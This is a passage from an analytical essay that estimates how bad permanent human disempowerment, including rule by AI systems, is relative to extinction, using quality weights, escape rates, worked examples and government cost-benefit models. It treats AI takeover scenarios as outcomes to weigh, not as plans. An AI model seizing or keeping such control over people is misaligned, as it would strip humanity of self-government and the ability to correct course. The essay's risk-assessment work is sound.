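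Some people go further and argue that the effects of everything except extinction fade over a long enough time. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects this and considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. The historical record supports the sceptics of lock-in when people run the institutions, but it is much weaker evidence about institutions run by copies of an AI system, because none has existed. This weakness is a good reason to take permanence seriously, but not to set λ to 0.

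The end of a regime can also be worse than its survival. Rulers who exploit people for their labour may eventually find a more efficient substitute and stop keeping people alive, much as farmers might stop raising animals if they could grow meat without them. An escape rate should exclude these endings, which belong in the estimate of how long people survive.

### What people can no longer improve

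Suppose that life today has a quality weight of 0.7. A free society has an even chance of raising it to 0.95 and otherwise stays at 0.7, so its expected weight is 0.825. A regime that keeps everyone at 0.7 forever loses each person an average of 0.125 quality-adjusted life years per year, and the loss ratio is 0.125/0.825, or about 0.15. A survey comparing life before and after the takeover would show no loss, because people lose the chance of a better future while their present lives stay the same.

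Correction matters because people rarely know in advance which changes will work. Suppose a new institution has an even chance of raising the weight to 0.95 or lowering it to 0.45. A society that must adopt it permanently or not at all gains nothing on average, since the expected weight is still 0.7. If the society can return to the old system after a failure, it ends up at 0.95 or 0.7, which averages 0.825. The gain of 0.125 is option value, the value of being able to choose later, when people know more. If recognising and reversing a failure takes 50 years out of 1,000, the gain is still about 0.119.

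An all-powerful ruler can change any policy overnight, but recognising that a policy has failed is often harder. Caplan describes how people under totalitarian rule were afraid to report bad news because it sounded like disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. AI rulers might be better informed but still have no reason to act on what people think of their lives.

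Some damage also outlasts the regime that caused it, such as the loss of a language or a division of space that later governments can't reverse. An escape rate alone doesn't account for this damage. Suppose a regime with a weight of 0.6 replaces a free society weighted at 0.9 for 1% of the next 10,000 years. If people recover fully, the loss ratio is about 0.003. If lasting damage keeps later generations at 0.85, the ratio is about 0.058, nearly all of it from the years after the escape.

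An analyst can include the expected improvements in the baseline future, as in the example with 0.825, or add option value as a separate item. Doing both would count the same loss twice.

### When free societies get worse

Free societies can decline as well as improve, which weakens the argument for keeping options open. If the society in the example had a 30% chance of rising to 0.95, a 30% chance of falling to 0.45 for good and a 40% chance of staying at 0.7, its expected weight would be 0.7. Locking in 0.7 would then be no worse on average. The argument holds only if improvements are larger or more likely than irreversible declines.

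Democracies can also turn back into dictatorships, so people living under a new dictatorship might have spent some of that time under one anyway. Suppose people escape from dictatorships at a rate of 3.5% a year and free societies fall into dictatorship at 1% a year. A takeover then adds about 22 years of dictatorship on average (1/(0.035 + 0.01)). If free societies never relapsed, it would add about 29 years.

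Lock-in can preserve good things too. If a regime guaranteed a weight of 0.9 forever and a free society could expect 0.825, the loss ratio would be −0.09, which is a gain. People who would like to make a ban on slavery or torture permanent already accept this reasoning in part. But people have to be right when they make something permanent, because they can't correct a mistake later. Djuve and colleagues count the extension of voting from men to all adults as a change of regime. Many men of the time would have thought that a law ruling out that change forever protected a good constitution.

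A narrow lock-in is easier to defend than a broad one. A permanent guarantee of free elections limits one kind of choice but protects people's ability to correct many other decisions. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests delaying irreversible decisions and including clauses in major treaties that require governments to reauthorise them. These clauses keep some option value, but they also let a later government abandon a protection worth keeping.

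### Could a stable tyranny be worth more than a risky free world?

A regime that prevented change might also prevent extinction. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, analyses a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski that makes it possible to calculate what this is worth. Each century that humanity survives has a value of v. The risk of extinction is r in every century, and extinction ends all value. Humanity survives i centuries with a probability of (1 − r)^i, and adding up the expected value of every century gives:

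**V = v(1 − r) / r**

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, and at 0.1% it is worth 999v. Thorstad uses the model to challenge the idea that reducing extinction risk is more valuable when the risk is high. Halving this century's risk is worth half of v whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. Halving a higher risk makes survival this century more likely by a larger amount, but the future is worth less if later centuries are equally dangerous.

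The same formula can make tyranny look attractive. Suppose a free world faces a 20% risk in every century, while a permanent regime halves the quality of life but lowers the risk to 1%. The free world is then worth 4v and the regime 0.5 × 99v, or 49.5v. The loss ratio is about −11.4, and the negative sign means that the regime counts as a large gain. The two futures would be about equal if life under the regime were only 4% as good as in the free world.

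The result changes completely when the assumptions about the free world do. In the table, the regime is always worth 49.5v.

| The free world | Value of the free world | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% risk in every century | 4v | −11.4 |
| 20% risk for ten centuries, then 1% | 14.2v | −2.5 |
| 20% risk for two centuries, then 1% | 64.8v | 0.24 |
| 20% risk for ever, with value growing in proportion to time | 20v | −1.5 |
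| 20% risk for ever, with value growing with the square of time | 180v | 0.73 |
| 10% risk of extinction and 10% risk of the same regime in every century | 28.75v | −0.72 |

The second and third rows assume what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will fall sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the free world's risk falls to 1% within three centuries, the free world is worth more than the regime. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. One argument for it is that humanity will spread to other planets, but he points out that this mainly protects against natural disasters. Ord puts natural existential risk at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks. Thorstad also doubts that growing wisdom or wealth would reduce the risk quickly enough.

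He leaves aside the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single controller able to manage the risks. That controller could be the kind of regime in the comparison, or one that people had chosen and could still remove.

The rows with growth add back the capacity to improve. Thorstad considers growth because later centuries may have more people, who live longer and better lives. If the free world keeps improving while the regime stagnates, rapid growth can outweigh even a permanent 20% risk. A regime that also grew would keep its advantage. But Caplan argues that stagnation helps totalitarian rulers stay in power, which counts against such a regime because its stability may depend on giving up growth.

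The last row corrects an inconsistency. Estimates of existential risk often include permanent tyranny, but the model treats every existential catastrophe as extinction. An analyst who uses such an estimate in the formula therefore values tyranny at zero when it is a risk to the free world, but at 49.5v when it is the alternative to the free world. Splitting the 20% risk equally between extinction and the same regime raises the value of the free world from 4v to 28.75v. Most of that value comes from the chance that the free world eventually becomes the regime, so the correction isn't an argument for freedom, but it does show how much of the original result came from the inconsistency.

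The 1% risk under the regime is also an assumption. A government that watched every laboratory might prevent an engineered pandemic, and Caplan accepts that totalitarian methods work well on problems the rulers take seriously, as when Stalin quickly developed nuclear weapons. But he thinks such regimes are worse at foreseeing disasters. The regime in the example is worth more than a free world with a constant 20% risk only if it keeps its own risk below about 11% per century.

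The result also depends on whose life-years are counted. For people with 40 years left, a risk of 20% per century removes only about 4% of their expected life-years, while the regime halves their quality of life. Their loss ratio is about 0.48, compared with −11.4 for the total over all future centuries.

The comparison is a weak defence of stable tyranny. It works only if a free world stays dangerous for centuries without improving much and the regime becomes safe at once. If the safety came mostly from a few measures, such as strict control of dangerous biological research, free governments could adopt them without accepting permanent rulers. The comparison still raises a serious problem for anyone who assumes that a free future would last as long as an unfree one, because a loss ratio that omits the risk of extinction after the takeover can have the wrong sign.

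## Combining the parts into an estimate and using it

To combine the descriptions, weights and durations into one loss ratio, an analyst has to estimate how likely each kind of regime is. Nobody has measured those probabilities, so the ones below are illustrative. They show how the parts fit together and which parts affect the ratio most.

### A worked example

Suppose humanity permanently loses control of its future and an analyst considers three outcomes. Comfortable custody, in which AI systems look after people well, has a probability of 50% and a quality weight of 0.8. Repression has a probability of 40% and a weight of 0.3. Deliberate cruelty has a probability of 10% and a weight of −1.

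The weights are loosely based on data. The 0.3 lies between the 0.14 and 0.44 implied by the Home Office's slavery figures, and −1 is the lowest answer that most time trade-off interviews allow. The baseline future has a weight of 0.8, below the 0.9 that English adults average for health, because a scale that includes freedom should deduct something for the influence people already lack. Giving custody the same 0.8 assumes that better medicine and more comfort exactly offset the loss of self-government, which many people would dispute.

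The average weight under disempowerment is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.42. If the regimes leave the number of people and the length of their lives unchanged, the loss ratio is:

**L = 1 − 0.42/0.8 = 0.475, or about 0.48**

People now alive have about 320 billion life-years left. They would lose 256 billion QALYs to extinction and about 122 billion to disempowerment, so the disempowerment loss is 0.475 times the extinction loss. Repression contributes 0.25 to that ratio, custody contributes nothing, and cruelty contributes 0.225 even though it is only a quarter as likely as repression.

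When populations or lifespans differ between outcomes, averaging the weights gives the wrong answer. The analyst has to work out the QALYs in each outcome first, multiply them by the outcome's probability (p) and add up the results:

**L = 1 − Σ(p × N × Y × q) / (N0 × Y0 × q0)**

### Which inputs decide the answer

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Average weight under the regime | Loss ratio |
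|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Baseline weight of 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Custody weight of 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Repression weight of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Cruelty 1% likely and custody 59% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Cruelty weight of −10 | −0.48 | 1.60 |
| Takeover kills 35% of people (counting only people now alive) | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Yearly escape rate of 1 in 100, over 10,000 years | 0.42 | 0.005 |
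| A thousandth as many people as in the baseline future | 0.42 | 0.9995 |

Reasonable disagreement about life under custody or repression moves the ratio by about a tenth. Cruelty can move it much further because its weight has no natural lower limit. The ratio passes 0.5 when the weight for cruelty falls below −1.2, and disempowerment becomes worse than extinction when it falls below −5.2. An analyst can't determine from interviews that stop at −1 whether the true weight is below either threshold. At a weight of −10, disempowerment is worse than extinction if cruelty is more than about 5.6% likely, assuming any change in the probability of cruelty is offset by an opposite change in the probability of custody.

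For anyone who counts future generations, population and duration matter more than all the weights together, and they interact. If people have a 1 in 100 chance of escape each year and recover everything afterwards, even a regime that keeps only a thousandth of the people has a ratio of about 0.01 over 10,000 years. If other powers have permanently taken the rest of the galaxy by the time they escape, the ratio stays near 1.

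The last row of the table also uses the same population for all three outcomes, which is rarely right. AI systems that keep people in custody might leave them a tiny share of the universe's resources, while a human dictator could fill star systems with subjects. If the population in custody is a thousandth of the population under each of the other two outcomes, the ratio is 0.97 instead of 0.9995. More importantly, nearly all the people in the calculation then live under repression or cruelty, so a cruelty weight just below −1.2 would make disempowerment worse than extinction.

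Several inputs can also be wrong at once. An optimist might put custody at 70%, repression at 28% with a weight of 0.5, and cruelty at 2%, which gives a ratio of 0.15. A pessimist might put custody at 30% with a weight of 0.6, repression at 50% with a weight of 0.1, and cruelty at 20% with a weight of −3, which gives a ratio of 1.46. Neither set is absurd, and both assume the same population size.

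### Combining moral views

The same three regimes have a ratio of 0.48 if only people now alive count. On the total view, the ratio is 0.9995 if the regimes leave humanity a thousandth of its future population. Someone who thinks the two views are equally likely to be right could average the ratios, which gives about 0.74.

They could instead add up the QALYs lost on each view, weighted by how likely the view is to be right. Suppose a free humanity would have settled 1,000 star systems with Earth-sized populations for a million years. The QALYs lost to extinction on the total view would then be 25 million times what people now alive would lose. The total view therefore dominates the sum, and the combined ratio is 0.98 even if that view has only a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

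The two methods differ in what they assume the views agree about. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists several ways to put moral theories on a common scale:

- Range assumes that all theories see the same difference in value between the best and worst possible outcomes.
- Best-zero assumes that they agree about the difference between the best outcome and one with no value, and worst-zero does the same for the worst outcome.
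- Variance assumes that value is equally spread out on every theory.
- Standard value picks two particular outcomes and assumes that all theories agree about the difference between them, for example the actual world and the same world with one more stubbed toe.

Averaging the loss ratios and adding QALYs are both cases of standard value, but they use different pairs of outcomes. Averaging uses the baseline future and extinction, so it assumes that extinction is equally bad on both views. Adding QALYs uses two outcomes that differ by one year of a living person's life, which counts as one QALY on either view. The choice between 0.74 and 0.9995 therefore depends on which pair an analyst holds fixed, and no fact about disempowerment can settle it.

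Adding QALYs is open to the essay's objection that such comparisons let ever more extreme theories dominate. If the total view dominates because it has more at stake, a stranger theory with a thousand times more at stake will dominate it in turn, unless that theory is a thousand times less likely to be right. It is hard to justify probabilities that fall that fast, so the total may not converge to a finite number.

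Averaging ratios avoids that problem but lets the person-affecting view dominate when the loss from extinction is small compared with the gain from very long lives. An earlier example gave a ratio of −16.5 for a regime that let people live 1,400 years at half quality when they would otherwise have had 40 good years. Averaging this with 0.9995 gives about −7.75. Scaling each view by its range across only the three outcomes being compared (the baseline, extinction and disempowerment) caps each view's influence and gives a ratio of about 0.05.

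Averaging is therefore reasonable when the baseline future is best and extinction is worst under every view, as in the 0.74 example. In other cases it is better to report each view's ratio and check whether the decision depends on which one is used. A policy that removes one percentage point of extinction risk can add up to 2.1 points of disempowerment risk and still be worthwhile at a ratio of 0.48, but only about one point at 0.9995. If it adds half a point, it is worthwhile at both ratios, so there is no need to combine them.

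### Strong World Government

In the Strong World Government case, a world government removes a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but permanently lowers the value of civilisation by 5%. *Beyond Existential Risk* splits the effect of such a policy into two parts:

**(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)**

Here P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x is the policy and b is doing nothing. If the future is worth 100 without the government and 95 with it, the first part is (1 − 0.99) × 100, a gain of 1. The second part is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5, so the government lowers expected value by 4. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the essay, describes this as saving the world in a way that makes it worse.

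The two parts cancel if the permanent loss is only 1%, or if it is 5% and the government removes a 5% risk of extinction.

The loss in this case is assumed to be mild and certain. A more realistic worry might be that the government would probably rule well but could turn into a regime that nobody can remove. If the probability of that is z, the government is worth having when z × L is less than 1%. The table gives the highest acceptable probability for each loss ratio.

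| Loss ratio | Source of the ratio | Highest acceptable chance of permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | Worked example | 2.1% |
| 0.74 | Average of the two moral views | 1.4% |
| 0.9995 | Total view with a thousandth of the people | 1.0% |
| 1.6 | Cruelty weight of −10 | 0.6% |

The 5% loss in the original case is equivalent to a 10.5% chance of disempowerment at the first of these ratios. Few people would hand total power to a government they thought had a one in ten chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, even to stop bioterrorism. But the acceptable probabilities lie between 0.6% and 2.1%, and nobody can forecast the behaviour of a world government that precisely, so uncertainty about the regime's future is a bigger obstacle here than uncertainty about the ratio.

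People now alive have even less reason to accept the original deal. If the 1% risk is spread evenly over a century and people otherwise have 40 years left, their chance of being killed is about 0.4%, and those killed lose about 20 years on average. Removing the risk would add only about 0.2% to their expected remaining years, while the 5% loss of quality would apply to every year they live.

A reader of *Against Maxipok* objected that nobody knows which policies reduce existential risk. Slowing AI down might help, or it might let less careful developers build it first. The objection is fair for many real policies. We can use a loss ratio to trade one risk against another, but not to estimate how much a policy changes either of them.

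Forethought suggests paying attention to any event where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. With the ratio of 0.48 from the worked example, a decision meets that threshold if it changes the probability of disempowerment by about 0.2 percentage points.

### Cost-benefit analysis for governments

Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on safety. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply it to nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They propose a decade of measures for the United States, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens and AI safety research. By their estimate, these would cost less than $400 billion and lower the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

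Their main calculation uses the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. With a low value of $7 million per life and a high discount rate of 7%, the measures are worth $646 billion. They also give a version in QALYs, valued at $100,000 each:

**0.001 × $100,000 × 14.58 billion × 5/9 ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $412 billion**

The 14.58 billion is the number of life-years Americans would have left, and 5/9 is the share of the world's population the catastrophe kills. The last term discounts a benefit that arrives in ten years.

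Shulman and Thornley include disempowerment in the probability of catastrophe but not in the benefits of preventing it. For AI, they use Ord's 10% estimate of existential risk over the next century, which covers unrecoverable dystopias as well as mass death. To value a catastrophe that people survive, an analyst can replace 5/9 with L, the loss ratio for people now alive. Reducing the risk of disempowerment by 0.1 percentage points is then worth $741 billion × L. If L is 0.48, that is about $352 billion, slightly less than the measures cost. They break even when L is 0.54. If the takeover also kills 35% of people, L rises to 0.66 and the value to $488 billion.

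These margins are too narrow to support a firm conclusion. The calculation also counts every life-year as a full QALY, and applying the baseline weight of 0.8 would cut all the figures by a fifth, including the $412 billion. But Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points a better estimate of the risk reduction from the measures, and with that reduction the benefits far exceed the costs in every version.

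Including disempowerment has a larger effect on measures that reduce one risk but increase the other. Suppose the package included surveillance powers that a future ruler could abuse. Each 0.1 points of added disempowerment risk would cost $352 billion. If the package prevents only 0.1 points of deadly catastrophe, it passes by $12 billion, so a 1 in 30,000 chance of enabling permanent tyranny would make it fail. If it prevents 0.5 points, it can add nearly half a point of disempowerment risk and still pass.

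Including disempowerment also weakens one of the paper's general arguments. Shulman and Thornley think governments that follow cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as governments that gave overwhelming weight to future generations, because the best ways to protect humanity's future also save many lives soon. This reasoning works for pandemics but not for comfortable custody. In the worked example, people now alive lose no QALYs under comfortable custody, but on the total view it destroys almost all the future's value. A government that counted only its citizens' QALYs would have no reason to prevent it.

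Counting what citizens would pay for things they value on moral grounds could close part of the gap. Shulman and Thornley support this, and note that American regulators have counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible. They calculate that $5 a year from each American would provide $1.65 billion annually for refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could begin to rebuild. Citizens might also pay to keep their descendants free, but refuges would do little against a regime that controlled the whole planet.

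### How much to spend on reducing AI risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

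In his model, a one-time extinction risk arrives after ten years. Without any spending it is 1%. Money can remove at most half of it, and one full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. People should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than the consumption they give up for it. With Jones's baseline values, the best share of GDP to spend each year, s, satisfies:

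**e^(6.93s) = 423 × r × (1 − s)²**

The left side grows as the easy ways of reducing risk run out. The right side contains the risk, r, and shrinks as spending leaves people with less to live on. For a risk of 1%, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP. In Jones's 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

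The model has no outcome in which people survive without power. If the same spending reduces both risks in the same proportion, an analyst can add disempowerment by setting r to the probability of extinction plus L times the probability of disempowerment. The first row below is Jones's result, and the other rows extend it.

| Risks without spending | Loss ratio | r | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
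| 1% extinction | – | 1% | 15.8% |
| 0.5% extinction and 0.5% disempowerment | 0.48 | 0.74% | 12.5% |
| 1% disempowerment | 0.48 | 0.48% | 7.7% |
| 1% extinction and 1% disempowerment | 0.48 | 1.48% | 20.0% |
| 1% extinction and 1% disempowerment | 1.6 | 2.6% | 25.9% |

If the original 1% already included disempowerment, separating it from extinction lowers the best amount to spend; otherwise, adding disempowerment raises that amount. Jones supports his range partly with surveys that asked AI researchers about both outcomes together, so either reading is possible. The ratio matters most when disempowerment is the only danger. At a 1% risk, any ratio below about 0.24 makes the best amount to spend zero.

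In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers the opposite trade, calculating the largest extinction risk worth accepting for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. Under a standard assumption about how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, that risk is 4.9%. It rises to 29% if AI also halves the death rate, because extra years of life don't lose value in the same way.

If failure means disempowerment instead of death, the highest acceptable probability of failure is G/(G + L), where G is the proportional gain from success and L is the loss ratio, measured against a future without the new AI. An extinction threshold of 4.9% implies a G of about 0.05. If L is 0.48, the threshold for disempowerment is 9.8%, or 46% if AI also halves the death rate. If L is 1.6, the thresholds fall to 3.1% and 20%. A society that used Jones's extinction thresholds for every AI disaster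 would accept too little risk of a mild regime and too much risk of a cruel one.

### What surveys have asked

No published survey appears to have asked people to trade extinction directly against permanent disempowerment. The closest historical questions come from the Cold War. During the Berlin crisis, Gallup asked people in Britain, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" Time reported that 31% chose Red, 21% preferred nuclear war to Communist rule and 48% refused to answer. About 60% of those who answered therefore chose survival under Communist rule.

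*Time* called the question loaded, and the question fits the comparison badly in other ways. Communist rule over Britain might have ended, and a nuclear war might have left survivors, although only 3% of Britons thought they had a good chance of living through one. *Better Dead Than Red*, an online exhibit about American civil defence, mentions a poll during the 1961 crisis in which 82% of Americans preferred nuclear war to communism. It doesn't give the pollster or the question, so the figure deserves little weight. If both results are roughly right, national politics and wording can change which option most people prefer.

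Surveys about AI usually combine the two outcomes in one question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean 16.2%. At a loss ratio of 0.48, a 5% risk of disempowerment alone is equivalent to a 2.4% risk of extinction, so the same answer could represent expected losses that differ by a factor of about two. Because of the word "similarly", respondents may also leave out milder kinds of disempowerment, and each has to decide which kinds to count.

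*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the same question for an audience at Harvard, whose average answer before the event was 50.5%. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Their answers are ambiguous in the same way, since we can't tell from a changed answer whether someone changed their mind about extinction or about disempowerment.

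*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) has respondents rate an AI-run dystopia and a collapse of civilisation separately, first for likelihood and then for impact, on a 100-point slider from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". This is the best of the three questionnaires for comparing outcomes, but it can't produce a loss ratio. The slider has no point for extinction, and someone who thinks one outcome is ten times worse than the other can still give both 100. The dystopia's examples include extreme poverty and constant surveillance, so its score would reflect much more than a loss of control, and the question doesn't describe the regime as permanent.

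Answers may also depend on how far ahead people think. Shulman and Thornley cite a study in which 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they added that life in the future would be much better than today. A survey about disempowerment should therefore describe the lost future as carefully as the regime. Otherwise some people will consider only their own lives while others consider all their descendants, and the average will mix a ratio like 0.48 with one like 0.9995.

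### Checking someone else's estimate

A reader who comes across a claim such as "disempowerment would be 90% as bad as extinction" can test it with six questions.

- What is the baseline future? The regimes in the worked example have a ratio of 0.48 if people would otherwise have lived another 40 years. If they would otherwise have lived 1,400 good years, and the regimes deny them the extra time, it is 0.985.
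- Whose life-years count, and how many people live in each outcome? An estimate near 1 often depends on lost settlements in space and says very little about how people would live under the regime.
- How low can the weights go? Many health surveys stop at −1. An estimate that includes torture should also show the result for a much lower weight, such as −10.
- How long does the regime last, and how long would a free society have lasted? "Permanent" is an assumption about the escape rate, and a comparison that ignores later extinction risks can have the wrong sign.
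- Does anything count twice? Someone may deduct lost freedom from a weight that already includes it, or discount years that impatient respondents have already discounted. A probability of existential catastrophe may also include the tyranny that the estimate treats as a separate risk.
- Is there a range, and does it include the point where the decision changes? If a policy breaks even at a ratio of 0.5, an estimate between 0.6 and 0.9 is precise enough to reject it, while one between 0.15 and 1.5 can't settle the matter, even if its midpoint has three decimal places.
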